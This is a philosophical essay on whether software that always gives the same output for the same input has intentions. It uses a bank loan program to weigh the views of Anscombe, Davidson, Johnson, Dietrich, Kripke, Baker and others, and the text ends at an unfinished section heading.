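# Machine intention: whether giving the same output for the same input makes software intentional

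## What "intention", "intentionality" and "deterministic" mean

An intention is a state of aiming to do something or bring something about, and it guides what the agent does. The philosophy of action studies intentions and agency, the capacity to act rather than just be a place where things happen. In *Action*, Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum compare a fire burning a log, ants building a nest and a person knitting a sweater. The fire is active in a weak sense and the ants in a stronger one, but a long tradition holds that only the knitter acts intentionally. Computer programs are hard to place in this series. Lynne Rudder Baker argued in 1981 that computers cannot act because they cannot form intentions, and Berkich (2018) works on a reply in *Machine Intentions*.

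A bank could use either of two versions of a program that approves a loan when the requested sum is above 3 thousand and below 7 thousand, and refuses every other request. One version is a decision tree, a program that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions. A programmer wrote this tree by hand with two questions: is the sum above 3 thousand, and if so, is it below 7 thousand? The other version is a neural network, which computes its output from its input using many numbers (weights) that training has set. The network gives the same answer as the tree for every sum. If a customer requests 8 thousand, both versions refuse. Did either version intend to refuse?

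One proposal, the determinism definition, holds that a machine's intention is its fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, however that mapping came about. Whether this is plausible depends a good deal on what "intention" and "fixed" mean, and people use both words loosely.

### Four things people call intentional

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe introduced her subject under three headings: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts. Philosophers also use "intentionality" as a technical term for something different. It is easy to mistake a claim about one of these four for a claim about another.

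Someone can intend to do a thing later without having done anything toward it. The philosopher Donald Davidson's example was a person who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts building it. A human clerk who says "I am going to refuse him on Friday" would be expressing an intention. A programmer who has read the bank's code might use almost the same words to say that the program is going to refuse Friday's request for 8 thousand, but the programmer would be making a prediction, as someone might predict that a kettle will boil. Anscombe separated the two by the justification a speaker would give. The clerk would offer reasons for refusing, while the programmer would offer evidence that a refusal will occur.

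The second sense of "intention" is doing something on purpose. Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". When a customer complains about a refusal, the bank's support desk may reply that the behaviour is intentional, meaning that it is not a bug. That is a claim about the people who set the limit, but it can be taken as the much stronger claim that the program refused on purpose.

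Intention can also mean the aim with which someone acts. Two clerks might both deliberately refuse a request for 8 thousand, one to protect the bank from bad debts and the other to protect the customer from a debt he cannot carry. So saying that a program refuses large loans is different from saying that it refuses them in order to limit the bank's losses, though it is easy to add the aim without thinking. The program would give the same answers if the bank had chosen the same limit to satisfy a regulator.

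Even in human cases, it is unsettled whether someone who knowingly causes harm without aiming at it does so intentionally. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into a house and knows that the water is poisoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that if he keeps pumping because it is his paid job, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he does not intend their deaths. Anscombe, however, defined intentional action by a range of answers the man could give, and saying that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job falls outside that range.

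Intentionality is the power of a mental state to be about something or to represent it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. Beliefs and hopes have intentionality, and so, in a borrowed way, do words and pictures. Intentions have it too, since every intention is an intention to do something, but a thing can have intentionality without having intentions. For example, a map of Lisbon is about Lisbon but doesn't intend anything. Similarly, a stored number in the loan program stands for the sum the customer wants, but accepting that the program has this much intentionality does not commit anyone to saying it has an intention.

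Anscombe thought it implausible that "intention" has a different sense under each of her three heads, and most philosophers since have looked for what unites them. The majority view takes intention for the future to be a mental state and explains the other two heads through it. Followers of Anscombe reply that to intend something is already to be under way towards doing it. The fixed mapping in the determinism definition looks like an intention for the future, because it is a standing condition that exists before any customer arrives. But the definition doesn't mention an aim, which is what the third head is about.

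### Deterministic functions, written and trained

In mathematics a function assigns exactly one output to each input. The bank's rule is a function. With *x* for the sum in thousands:

f(*x*) = approve if 3 < *x* < 7, and refuse otherwise.

(A request for exactly 3 or exactly 7 thousand fails.) A program is deterministic when it always gives the same output for the same input. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), a paper about randomness in language models, borrows a finer distinction from high-performance computing. External determinism means the same final result on every run, and internal determinism means the same steps as well. A tree that tests the lower limit first on some runs and the upper limit first on others has only external determinism, because its steps vary but its answers don't. The determinism definition requires only external determinism, because it refers only to inputs and outputs.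 Since the handwritten tree and the network compute the same f, they must have the same intention under that definition.

Whether a program is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. A program that approves a sum of 5 thousand in the morning and refuses the same sum after lunch is not deterministic if the sum is its only input, but it may be if the time is also an input.

Philosophers also use "determinism" for a thesis about the whole world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines it as the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, natural law fixes the way things go thereafter. Whether that thesis is true doesn't settle whether a program is deterministic. A program can be deterministic in a world with real chance, as long as chance doesn't affect its output. The morning-and-afternoon program could still give two answers to the same sum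 in a world without chance.

A trained network has a fixed mapping because its weights stop changing when training ends. The network is trained on examples, here past loan requests paired with the right answers. The training procedure compares the network's output with the right answer and adjusts the weights a little to reduce the error, repeating this many times. When the bank later runs the network on a new request, the computer combines the request arithmetically with the stored weights and outputs "approve" or "refuse", without changing the weights. The same rule therefore applies to every customer unless the bank trains the network again.

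In a language model, a network that produces text, training fixes probabilities rather than a single output for each input. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) describes the model as its weights together with the probabilities that those weights induce over sequences of text. The running program then usually samples, picking each next word at random according to the probabilities. In computer science, a "policy" is a rule that fixes what a system does in each situation, or with what probability. The term covers both the loan network and the language model. An operator can switch sampling off by having the program always take the most likely word, but *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that this gives a deterministic mapping only if the underlying hardware and software are deterministic.

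*Probabilistic "Copies"* reports extracting a nearly verbatim copy of the first Harry Potter book from the model Llama 3.1 70B, which gave the same output for the same prompt on the hardware used. In commercial products, companies add software that processes prompts and filters replies, so the mapping from a customer's question to the answer on the screen belongs to the whole product. A defender of the determinism definition would have to say whether the intention is that mapping or the model's own.

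### Predictability and reliability

Determinism and predictability are different properties, though people often treat "deterministic" as another word for "predictable". The mathematician Laplace encouraged this two centuries ago by imagining an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and can therefore calculate the whole future. For predictors like us, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the two properties as "simply not logically connected at all". Chaotic systems can follow deterministic laws and still defeat forecasters, since a tiny error about the starting state grows until the forecast is worthless. Similarly, a customer who has never seen the bank's limits cannot tell what the program will do with a request for 6.5 thousand. A program can also be highly predictable without being deterministic. If the bank's program refused one eligible request in a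 thousand at random, a forecaster who always said "approve" for a request of 5 thousand would be right 99.9 percent of the time.

Reliability is a third, broader property. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide it into four parts, drawing on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is behaving the same way on repeated runs, and robustness is continuing to work well when conditions or wording change. They use "predictability" in their own sense, to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its actual success, and "safety" to mean how much harm its failures do.

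Only consistency comes close to determinism. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, take the share of successes, *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. A task that succeeds in all ten of ten runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in five scores 0. A task that fails in all ten also scores 1. If the bank's programmer had typed 8 instead of 7 as the upper limit, the program would wrongly approve every request for 7.5 thousand, with perfect consistency. A program that handles "5" correctly but rejects "5,000" as unreadable is also deterministic, but it isn't robust.

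Removing randomness also doesn't always make a system more reliable. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared ordinary sampling with runs without sampling randomness, using models that carry out tasks by operating a computer. Without the randomness, OpenCUA and UI-TARS-1.5 became more reliable, but a Qwen model became less reliable. So doing well at what its owners want is poor evidence that a system has a fixed mapping, and vice versa.

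### Davidson's account of intentional action

The most widely accepted theory of what makes human action intentional goes back to Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection whose first paper dates from 1963. On this theory, an action is intentional when a desire and a belief cause it in the right way. The desire can be any favourable attitude, including a sense of duty, and the belief is that the action will serve that desire.

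Davidson's example is a man who flips a switch to turn on the light and, in doing so, alerts a prowler outside. Davidson counted this as one action with several descriptions. The action is intentional under the description "turning on the light", because the man wanted light and believed the switch would provide it, but not under the description "alerting the prowler".

Davidson insisted on causes because a person can have a reason for doing something, do it, and yet not do it for that reason. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum describe a man called Larry who goes to the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson held that if Larry went for the haircut, that can only be because the desire for a haircut is the one that caused him to go.

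The words "in the right way" are needed because a desire and a belief can cause the very movement they would justify without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber holding another man on a rope, who wants to be rid of the weight and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands slip, but he has not let go intentionally. Davidson despaired of spelling out what the right way is. Later writers have suggested that the desire must keep guiding the movement as it happens, or that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. The climber's slip fails the second test, because his hands would have slipped even if he had noticed a safety latch on the rope. Davidson also changed his mind about the squirrel house. By 1978 he accepted that a person can have an intention and never act on it, and he came to regard this as the basic case.

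Berkich restates the account as three conditions (a favourable attitude, a belief about means, and the right causal link) and argues that none of them requires self-consciousness, so a machine might in principle meet them. Davidson would have been reluctant to agree, since he denied that even animals have beliefs. To show that the loan program meets the conditions, one would have to find something in it that works as a desire for some outcome and something that works as a belief that refusing will help, and then show that the two together produce the refusal. A complete table of sums and answers would not settle the matter, because it does not show what causes the answers.

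### Five views of the loan program

Under the determinism definition, always mapping the same input to the same output is enough for intention, so the tree and the network both intend to refuse 8 thousand. Those who trace intentions to designers and users reply that the program has at most a derived intention, which we credit to it only because the bank has it. Others hold that intention requires the freedom to do otherwise, which makes a fixed response evidence against intention. For those who see intention as a pattern in behaviour, the program has one if crediting it with aims helps us predict what it will do. On the last view, to have an intention is to act for the sake of an outcome, so the program has one only if it refuses in order to bring something about.

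## The view that a fixed response to input is the machine's intention

A defender of the determinism definition holds that the bank's loan program intends to refuse 8 thousand because it refuses 8 thousand every time. The strong form of the definition is:

A machine intends to give output *y* to input *x* if and only if it gives *y* every time it receives *x*.

The "if and only if" makes determinism both sufficient and necessary for intention. On this view, the loan program intends to refuse 8 thousand and approve 5 thousand, and its whole intention is the function f, the complete set of such input-output pairs. A language model that samples its words has no intention to produce any particular sentence, but it acquires one if the operator turns sampling off and the hardware always gives the same result.

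The weak form drops the "only if" and is limited to designed machines: if such a machine gives *y* every time it receives *x*, it intends to give *y* in response to *x*. This leaves open whether a sampling program can have intentions, so a program that reliably reaches a goal by partly random steps would be a problem only for the strong form.

Neither form of the definition seems to have a published defender. The closest is the philosopher Deborah Johnson's account of artifacts in *Computer systems* (2006), which builds on her work with Thomas Powers, but Johnson denies that computers intend anything. Anyone arguing for the definition has to draw on writers who held similar views.

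### Johnson's account of artifacts

Johnson asked whether computers can be moral agents. In her account, artifacts turn input into output, which she and Powers modelled on a mathematical function in a 2005 manuscript. A search engine's results, for example, depend on the words someone types and on the engine's design, and the programmer didn't have to write down every result in advance. Even before anyone types, the engine is "poised to behave in certain ways", and Johnson calls this readiness its intentionality. She also writes that artifacts produce "unique outputs" for their inputs, which is close to calling them deterministic.

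A designer makes the artifact ready to respond in a chosen way. Designing requires the ability to represent how things might be and to act on that representation. The artifact then does nothing until a user supplies input. In the loan case, the bank's programmer sets the limits, a customer asks for 8 thousand, and the program refuses. Johnson attributes intentionality to the designer, the artifact and the user, and thinks a moral assessment can start from any of them.

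She stops short of crediting the artifact with an intention, however. From the philosophy of action she takes five conditions:

- The agent has internal mental states, including an "intending to act".
- Something outward happens, such as a movement of the body.
- The internal states cause it.
- It has an effect on the world.
- The effect falls on someone whom it can harm or help.

The loan program's refusal meets the last four conditions, since a state of the computer causes a message on a screen and a customer goes without money. It fails the first because, according to Johnson, computers have no mental states. She adds that even if we called some of their states mental, none would be an intention to act, because such an intention arises from freedom. On her account, a computer is directed at things in the world, much as the map of Lisbon is about Lisbon, but it does not intend any of them.

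Her example of a very simple artifact is a landmine. If *p* is the pressure on it and *p*₀ the pressure needed to set it off, its function is:

g(*p*) = explode if *p* > *p*₀, and do nothing otherwise.

Johnson imagines a child who steps on the mine many years after the battle for which soldiers laid it. The mine responds in the same way to any sufficient weight, so under the determinism definition it intended to explode under the child. Johnson instead says that neither the designers nor the soldiers intended to kill that child, but that their intentions explain why the mine was in the field and why it went off. She also thinks it is a mistake to call the mine autonomous, because people arranged for it to work independently. In later work with Noorman, which Tollon discusses, she distinguished two senses of the word. Engineers call a system autonomous when it can act without substantive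 human control, as the mine can, while moral philosophers use the word for something that grounds responsibility.

Johnson argues that it would make no difference if the artifact could learn. She considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a piece of malicious software, in each one. It keeps track of which techniques work on which kinds of machine and gets more efficient, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. In her view, the program still learns in the way its programmer set it to learn, and it still behaves as it must. The designer's ignorance shows only that the designer has taken a risk with other people's computers.

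A defender of the determinism definition could accept this but would have to say what the program's input is. The program may try one technique on Monday and a different one on Friday against two identical computers. If the target computer is the only input, the program is not deterministic and, on the strong form, has no intention about how to break in. If its record of past attempts is also input, the program may be deterministic. But that record keeps growing, so the program may never receive the same input twice, and we would then learn very little about it by asking whether it gives the same output every time. The loan network doesn't have this problem because its weights no longer change.

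### What can be said for the definition

Everitt and co-authors (2024) note that no theory of intention for AI agents has won universal acceptance, so a definition that anyone can apply is fairly attractive. To test whether the loan program intends to refuse 8 thousand, one can enter that amount a hundred times and count the refusals. A single approval would refute the claim, and the tester needs neither the program's code nor the bank's internal papers. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed studying both animals and machines this way, by relating output to input without examining internal structure.

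The test is better at refuting than at confirming. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* presents a puzzle that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982, about an invented operation called quaddition:

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

If nobody has tried a calculator on numbers of 57 or more, its record so far is consistent with both adding and quadding, which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. A defender of the view can probably accept this, because there is still a fact about what the calculator would display for 68 + 57, and the definition identifies the intention with the whole mapping from inputs to outputs, including the part nobody has checked.

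The definition also requires no view about consciousness, so people who disagree about whether a neural network could feel anything can still agree on what it intends. Johnson and Powers similarly held, in *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2009), that artifacts have a kind of intentionality whether or not they are intelligent or conscious.

Finally, the definition separates settled behaviour from some accidents. If a power surge makes the loan program approve 8 thousand once, nobody would say that the program meant to. Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, describes a computer that kills a man called Jones. We would be tempted to treat the computer as an agent if its software did this in normal operation, but not if a surge had switched some of its circuits. The definition leads to the same conclusions, because what happens in a surge is not what the machine always does. But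 Powers requires more than regularity. By 2013 he had moved away from his joint position with Johnson and argued that a computer would act only if its own intentional states caused its behaviour and were its reasons for it.

Some people have the opposite intuition, that a machine shows intention when it stops doing what is expected. *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) traces this to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers. Babbage would demonstrate a program that counted from 1 to 100 in steps of one, then continued in steps of two (102, 104, 106). He used it to explain miracles as part of a deeper plan, and the paper concludes that a machine which just keeps doing the same predictable thing is "simply a machine". Yet the deeper plan was Babbage's, and his machine followed a single fixed rule throughout: add 1 below 100, and add 2 from then on. It surprised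 people because they didn't know the rule. The example therefore counts against equating intention with predictability, but the determinism definition doesn't equate them.

### Dietrich on computers and decisions

Dietrich (1990), in *Computationalism*, rejects the contrast many people would draw between the loan program, which merely follows its rule, and a human clerk, who decides. Computationalism is the hypothesis that cognition consists in computing functions. Dietrich doesn't try to prove it, but he argues that if it is true, humans and computers both have intentionality and neither makes decisions. This is almost exactly the reverse of what people tend to think, which is that only humans have intentionality but both make decisions.

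The argument about intentionality is that we can't explain a system as computing a function without treating its states as standing for something. In this sense, even a thermostat's states have content. Dietrich adds a case in which the machine's own operation depends on the content. A program computing *x* + 1 must look up what *x* stands for, perhaps the symbol "6", and can't continue if *x* stands for nothing. He concludes that *x* has a meaning for the machine as well as for us, though the machine isn't conscious of it.

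Dietrich uses "decision" in its ordinary sense, an act of will that selects one of several options. Programs instead have branches, which compute one function if a condition holds and another if it doesn't. The procedure and the input together determine which branch follows. Dietrich applies this to his own choice between working on his paper and watching football. Suppose he runs the procedure "if duty outweighs the desire for fun, write; otherwise watch football". If duty outweighs fun, the writing follows automatically, leaving nothing for a will to do. He explains agonising over a choice as a loop in which two competing goals keep changing the weights, one making duty more important and the other less, until another routine stops it, if necessary by something like a coin toss.

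The handwritten loan program consists of two such branches. If Dietrich is right, the fact that it only branches doesn't show that it lacks an intention, because the clerk only branches too. But this doesn't establish the determinism definition. Someone who accepts Dietrich's argument might conclude that neither the clerk nor the program has intentions in the ordinary sense, and Dietrich never says that an intention is a mapping from inputs to outputs.

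Dietrich also thinks we usually can't tell what a system computes from its mapping alone. He compares two devices that both answer 28 when given 4 × 7. One adds up four sevens, while the other finds the answer in a stored table. He calls only the first a multiplier, because someone had to work out the products before building the second. If we could not open the devices and they matched even in speed and heat, he would let us call both multipliers. The determinism definition ignores how the devices work, so if they give the same answers, they have the same intentions.

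### Burgess on randomness and repetition

Burgess (2025), in *On The Role of Intentionality in Knowledge Representation*, seems at first to offer more direct support, because he treats intentionality as a measure of "the degree of non-randomness over some scale". His aim is practical. He wants a cheap way to pick out the significant phrases in a text, without training a large model. One of his formulas gives a phrase the score

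I = Φ*W* / (1 + exp(Φ/Φ₀ − ρ)),

where Φ is how often the phrase occurs, *W* is the work of producing it (roughly its length), Φ₀ is a threshold frequency and ρ is a constant. To see how the formula behaves, set ρ to zero and measure the score in units of Φ₀*W*. A phrase that occurs at a tenth of the threshold frequency scores about 0.05, and one at the threshold scores about 0.27. At ten times the threshold the score falls to about 0.0005. Burgess regards very rare patterns as likely accidents and very common ones as habit or padding. When he tried his methods on several texts, an Obama inaugural speech came out rich in intentional phrases with very little background, as he expected of a prepared speech.

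This only partly supports the determinism definition, because both randomness and constant repetition lower the score. If nearly every customer asked for too much, the loan program's long run of refusals would look like padding.

Burgess's score describes patterns in a stream of signals, so it also doesn't measure determinism, which is a relation between inputs and outputs. A deterministic program with varied inputs can produce a stream in which nothing repeats. In his theory the observer judges intentionality, and he doesn't claim to discover what the source of the signals really intends. He calls his measure "somewhat ad hoc".

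### Sticks, hash functions and crashes

The definition is weakest as a sufficient condition, because so many things respond to input in a fixed way. Johnson mentions a stick. If someone throws it and it hits a rock, an identical throw in identical conditions would make it hit the rock again. The throw is the input and the collision is the output. If the strong form applies to anything that turns inputs into outputs, the stick intends to hit the rock.

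Dietrich faced a similar difficulty about computation. An object lowered into water could count as computing Archimedes' principle, and a cyclist pumping up a flat tyre, together with the pump and the tyre, as computing the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. He thought this was wrong, doubted that the known solutions worked, and restricted himself to clear cases. That is reasonable for someone explaining cognition, but someone who claims that determinism is sufficient for intention has to accept every case that meets the condition.

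Excluding sticks and water from the definition doesn't help much, because some computer programs are also problem cases for it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different one. Programmers use hash functions to check whether a file has changed. Under the definition, the program has a separate intention for each possible file, to give it one particular string, even though nobody, including the programmer, cares which string belongs to which file.

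Making changes detectable is a sensible description of what the program is for, and a defender might say the program intends it, but the mapping contains only files and strings. In Davidson's example, a man flips a light switch, and by that one action he intentionally turns on the light and unintentionally alerts a prowler. To say what someone intends, we need to know under which description they intended the action, and a list of inputs and outputs doesn't show which description that is.

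Suppose the bank's programmer has left a faulty line in the loan program, so that it crashes whenever a customer asks for exactly 5 thousand. The definition implies that the program intends to crash on 5 thousand, but everyone at the bank would call the crash a bug. They can call it that because they compare the program's behavior with what it is supposed to do, which the mapping does not include.

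Kripke used the same kind of case against the theory that a speaker's dispositions, the answers she would give if asked, determine what she means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who answers 6 + 5 with 10, 6 + 6 with 11, and 6 + 7 with 12. We would like to say that she means addition and keeps making the same mistake. On the dispositional theory, her answers show that she means something other than addition, so she isn't making a mistake. Kripke objected that what a speaker means determines how she ought to answer, while her dispositions only determine how she does answer. The puzzle applies to intention as well as meaning. Feser (2012) extends it to computers in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explaining that whether an output is a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running, and the program is what we were trying to infer from the outputs. The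 dispositional theory still has defenders, including Paul Horwich and Hannah Ginsborg, so Kripke's argument is not a decisive refutation, but the determinism definition would need a similar defence.

One could accept that the program intends to crash and that the bank intends something else, but one would then also have to accept that the program can hardly ever fail to do what it intends, because its intention is whatever it always does. A clerk who means to refuse a request but stamps the wrong form has failed to carry out his intention.

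Only a fault such as the power surge could produce a mismatch, and the strong form handles that case badly. If the program wrongly approves 8 thousand once in ten years, it has not refused 8 thousand every time, so on a strict reading it never intended to refuse it. A defender will want to add "when it is working properly", and Dietrich needs the same proviso when he says that one step of a program is sufficient for the next. The definition then depends on a standard of proper working, which the mapping doesn't supply.

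### Restricting the definition to designed things

The weak form seems to solve this problem, since design can supply a standard. It also excludes the stick. Johnson grants that natural objects turn inputs into outputs as artifacts do, but denies them intentionality because nobody designed them. The restriction to designed things still seems to include the trained loan network. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that training always starts with an objective that some person chose, and that every output is attributable to earlier human choices. Someone at the bank chose the examples and the measure of error, even if nobody considered a request for 6,483.

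The problem is that design, not determinism, now makes the difference. Johnson describes a tribesman who picks up a stick and throws it at an animal as a spear, which makes it both a natural object and a tool. The stick responds to force just as it did on the ground. Or suppose two boulders each roll downhill whenever someone steps on a certain ledge. A landslide left one there, and a trapper balanced the other. Both respond to the same input in the same way, but under the weak form only the trapper's boulder intends to roll.

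The weak form still counts the hash function and the crash as intentional, since both belong to designed programs. It also counts clocks. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful, and the clock was one of their counterexamples. People design clocks for a purpose, and a clock's movement is orderly, but it isn't directed towards a final state. By contrast, they counted a torpedo that seeks its target as purposeful. Both kinds of machine can be deterministic, in their view, so a fixed mapping doesn't show which kind a machine is. The clock example suggests that a designer's purpose and a fixed response together are not enough to give a machine a purpose of its own.

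A defender could narrow the definition once more, to outputs that the designer meant the machine to give. The refusal of 8 thousand then counts as intended and the crash on 5 thousand doesn't, which is what most people would want. *Computational Intention* describes how such a standard works for a program that computes greatest common divisors. The program is correct if its outputs agree with the mathematical definition, but that definition is the program's standard only because someone treats it as the standard. In the loan case, the standard is the bank's rule, and it applies because the bank adopted it.

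If the designer's purposes settle which outputs are intended, it is hard to see why the outputs need to be fixed. The makers of a lottery machine want it to give unpredictable numbers, so by this standard its outputs are intended just as the loan program's are, even though it answers the same press of a button differently each time. Conversely, the crash on 5 thousand is a fixed response that nobody intended.

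Determinism can still matter to the people involved. A bank that wants every oversized request refused has a good reason to use a program that never varies, and customers who notice this consistency can learn something about the bank's policy, and so about what the bank intends.

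## The view that the intentions belong to designers and users

If the bank had printed its loan limits on a card for a clerk to follow, the intention to refuse a loan of 8 thousand would be the bank's, not the card's. On the view that machine intentions are derived, the loan program is much like the card, except that it can apply the limits without a clerk. Berkich describes a similar claim about agency, that a machine has at most an agency derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer.

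The view combines two claims, that the machine has no intention of its own and that human intentions account for what it does. Neither claim implies the other. A boulder has no intentions, but no human intention explains why it rolls. A general's plan may account for what a soldier does, even though the soldier also intends every step.

### Baker's argument that computers cannot act

Lynne Rudder Baker's 1981 argument is about the machine's lack of intentions. In Berkich's presentation it runs:

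1. An agent must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.
4. So machines are not agents.

Berkich notes that Baker wanted to conclude that computers *cannot* act, not just that they don't, so she needs to show that no machine could ever have a first-person perspective.

Baker thought it nearly self-evident that agents form intentions. She connected intentions with a first-person perspective by borrowing an account from the philosopher Castañeda, on which intending to do A means being disposed to think, and endorse, "I shall do A". Baker calls this perspective irreducible because no name or description can replace the word "I". Oedipus, for example, demanded that the killer of Laius be found without realising that he was the killer, so he was thinking about himself without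 knowing it. She added that anyone with a first-person perspective can recognise their thoughts as their own, which takes self-consciousness.

Baker denies machines first-person knowledge because they only apply rules to separate pieces of input, and no amount of third-person information compels anyone to shift to first-person knowledge. Suppose the loan program could read the bank's records and found the entry "Program 12 refused a request for 8 thousand". Baker holds that even if the loan program were itself Program 12, it could read any number of such entries without ever thinking "I refused him".

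I think this is the weakest step in the argument. Third-person facts don't compel people to think "I" either, yet something in a human brain produces the first-person perspective. So even if such facts never entail first-person knowledge, that doesn't rule out a process in a machine that produces it.

If Baker was right, computers cannot lie, because lying requires an intention to deceive, and they cannot make promises, ask questions or assert anything either. The words "we cannot offer you this loan" on the customer's screen would be the bank's statement, not the program's. Her argument also reverses the determinism definition, since she uses the fact that the program operates by rules as part of her case against its having intentions.

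### Intention without self-consciousness

Berkich denies that intentions need a first-person perspective of Baker's kind. He replaces Castañeda's account with Davidson's, whose conditions (a favourable attitude, a belief about means and the right causal link) don't mention the word "I". He doesn't argue that machines might be self-conscious, and thinks it would be rash for a roboticist to say so, given how little anyone can explain about consciousness.

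Baker could answer that Davidson's account still implicitly relies on the word "I". On that account, a clerk who refuses a loan to protect the bank must believe that by refusing he will protect it, and that is a belief about himself. Berkich distinguishes two readings of this belief. On the *de dicto* reading, the clerk thinks "by refusing, *I* will protect the bank", which presupposes self-consciousness. On the *de re* reading, he believes *of* someone, who is in fact himself, that this person's refusing will protect the bank. Berkich thinks the *de re* reading is enough for intention, and it requires only that the agent represent itself, as a robot does if its map contains a marker for its own position.

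He imagines Thog, a caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger, to show that Baker asks too much even of people. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree to avoid the tiger" before climbing, he would probably be eaten. The example is weaker than it looks, because Castañeda's account requires a disposition to have the thought, and Thog could have that disposition without spending any time on the thought.

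The case of Oedipus is also a problem for Berkich. Oedipus believes that the killer of Laius, who is in fact Oedipus himself, ought to be punished, but he doesn't intend to punish himself. So a belief that happens to be about oneself is not enough. The self-representation must also be connected in the right way to what the agent does. It seems a machine could have this connection. If a robot turns its own wheels because the marker on its map gets close to a rock, the marker serves some of the same function for the robot that "I" does for us.

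Berkich's example is the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control set their destinations, but the rovers built their own maps, compared routes by slope and obstacles, and chose one. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

He also thinks Baker had too narrow an idea of programming. He describes a wind-up toy car that follows a route set by notches in a plastic disk. Whoever cuts the disk determines the route, and Baker seems to have thought of all programs this way. A Mars rover is more like a car that senses obstacles and cuts new notches in its own disk when it meets one. The information for those notches comes from Mars, not from the programmer. A defender of derived intention can reply, as Johnson did about programs that learn, that the programmer still supplied the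 rule for cutting the notches.

Baker later weakened her requirement for agency. In papers from 1998 and 2011 and a book from 2013, she came to distinguish a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. Only persons have the robust kind, which involves a concept of oneself. Infants and many animals have the rudimentary kind, and with it a minimal form of agency. A dog that buries a bone and later digs it up reasons from her own point of view, without having to think about herself. Baker renders this reasoning as "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there."

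Baker also denied that being made for a purpose makes artifacts a lesser sort of object. She thought the line between artifacts and natural objects was getting blurred, for example by viruses that scientists engineer to kill cancer cells. If she is right, the fact that somebody designed a machine doesn't by itself rule out its having intentions.

Berkich suggests that artifacts might have a rudimentary perspective and so a minimal agency, though he grants that Baker might still deny that anyone could program even this much. His suggestion would support the case for the rover much more than the case for the loan program. The loan program, whether a handwritten tree or a trained network, holds no information about where it is or what it could do next, and has nothing like the dog's point of view. One can therefore accept Berkich's reply and still think that the only intention behind the refusal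 is the bank's.

### The Berlin key and trust in medical AI

Doctors who use AI have a practical reason to care whose intentions are behind it. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* draws the usual contrast between relying on a bridge and trusting a colleague. Only the colleague can betray us, because only she can make a commitment. Critics such as Hatherley conclude that doctors can rely on a diagnostic program but can't trust it, since it has no motives.

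Georg Starke and colleagues replied in *Intentional machines* (2022), which is also a chapter of Starke's doctoral thesis, *Trusting Black-Box Algorithms?* (2022). They assume for the sake of argument that trust depends on motives. Patients might then trust a program indirectly, by trusting the people who develop and regulate it. To trust it directly, they would have to regard it as a somewhat independent agent to which we can ascribe intentions.

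To make the second possibility plausible, they use the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a door key common in Berlin apartment houses in the early twentieth century. After unlocking the front door, a tenant cannot pull the key back out. She has to push it through the keyhole, go in, and lock the door before the key will come free. The landlord wants the door locked at night, and the key makes every tenant lock it. Latour argued that the key does more than pass on the landlord's wish, because the relation between landlord and tenants couldn't exist in this form without it. He was prepared to call the key a social actor.

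Starke and colleagues say that a medical program has intentions in a similar, weak sense. In their view, the intentions are "manifest in a system due to its embeddedness in a given social context", rather than developed by the program on its own.

They then divide trust into competence, intentions and reliability. Suppose someone says, "I don't trust Billy with that chainsaw". If Billy is four, the speaker doubts his competence and should take the chainsaw away. If he is an angry lumberjack of forty, the speaker doubts his intentions and should run. Reliability concerns whether something breaks down. A program that detects growths in the bowel better than any other is highly competent, but it isn't reliable if it keeps crashing during examinations.

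On this scheme, steady functioning is evidence of reliability, not of intention. If a loan program has never failed to answer in ten years, a customer has reason to trust its reliability. To judge its intentions, the customer would have to ask why it answers as it does, for instance whether the bank set the limits to suit a business partner. Starke and colleagues mention financial conflicts of interest, secrecy about a system's development and bias against certain patients as reasons to distrust a program's intentions.

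But conflicts of interest and secrecy are facts about people, and the authors call the intentions in question "derived or indirect", so it isn't clear that they have shown how anyone could trust a program *directly*. The argument from Latour's key has the same problem. The key may well belong in any description of how Berlin tenants lived, but its shape, the landlord's wish and the tenant's hand explain everything it does. If the landlord stopped caring about the door, the key would still make tenants lock it, and it would be odd to say that the key still wanted the door locked.

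### Human intentions at each stage of machine learning

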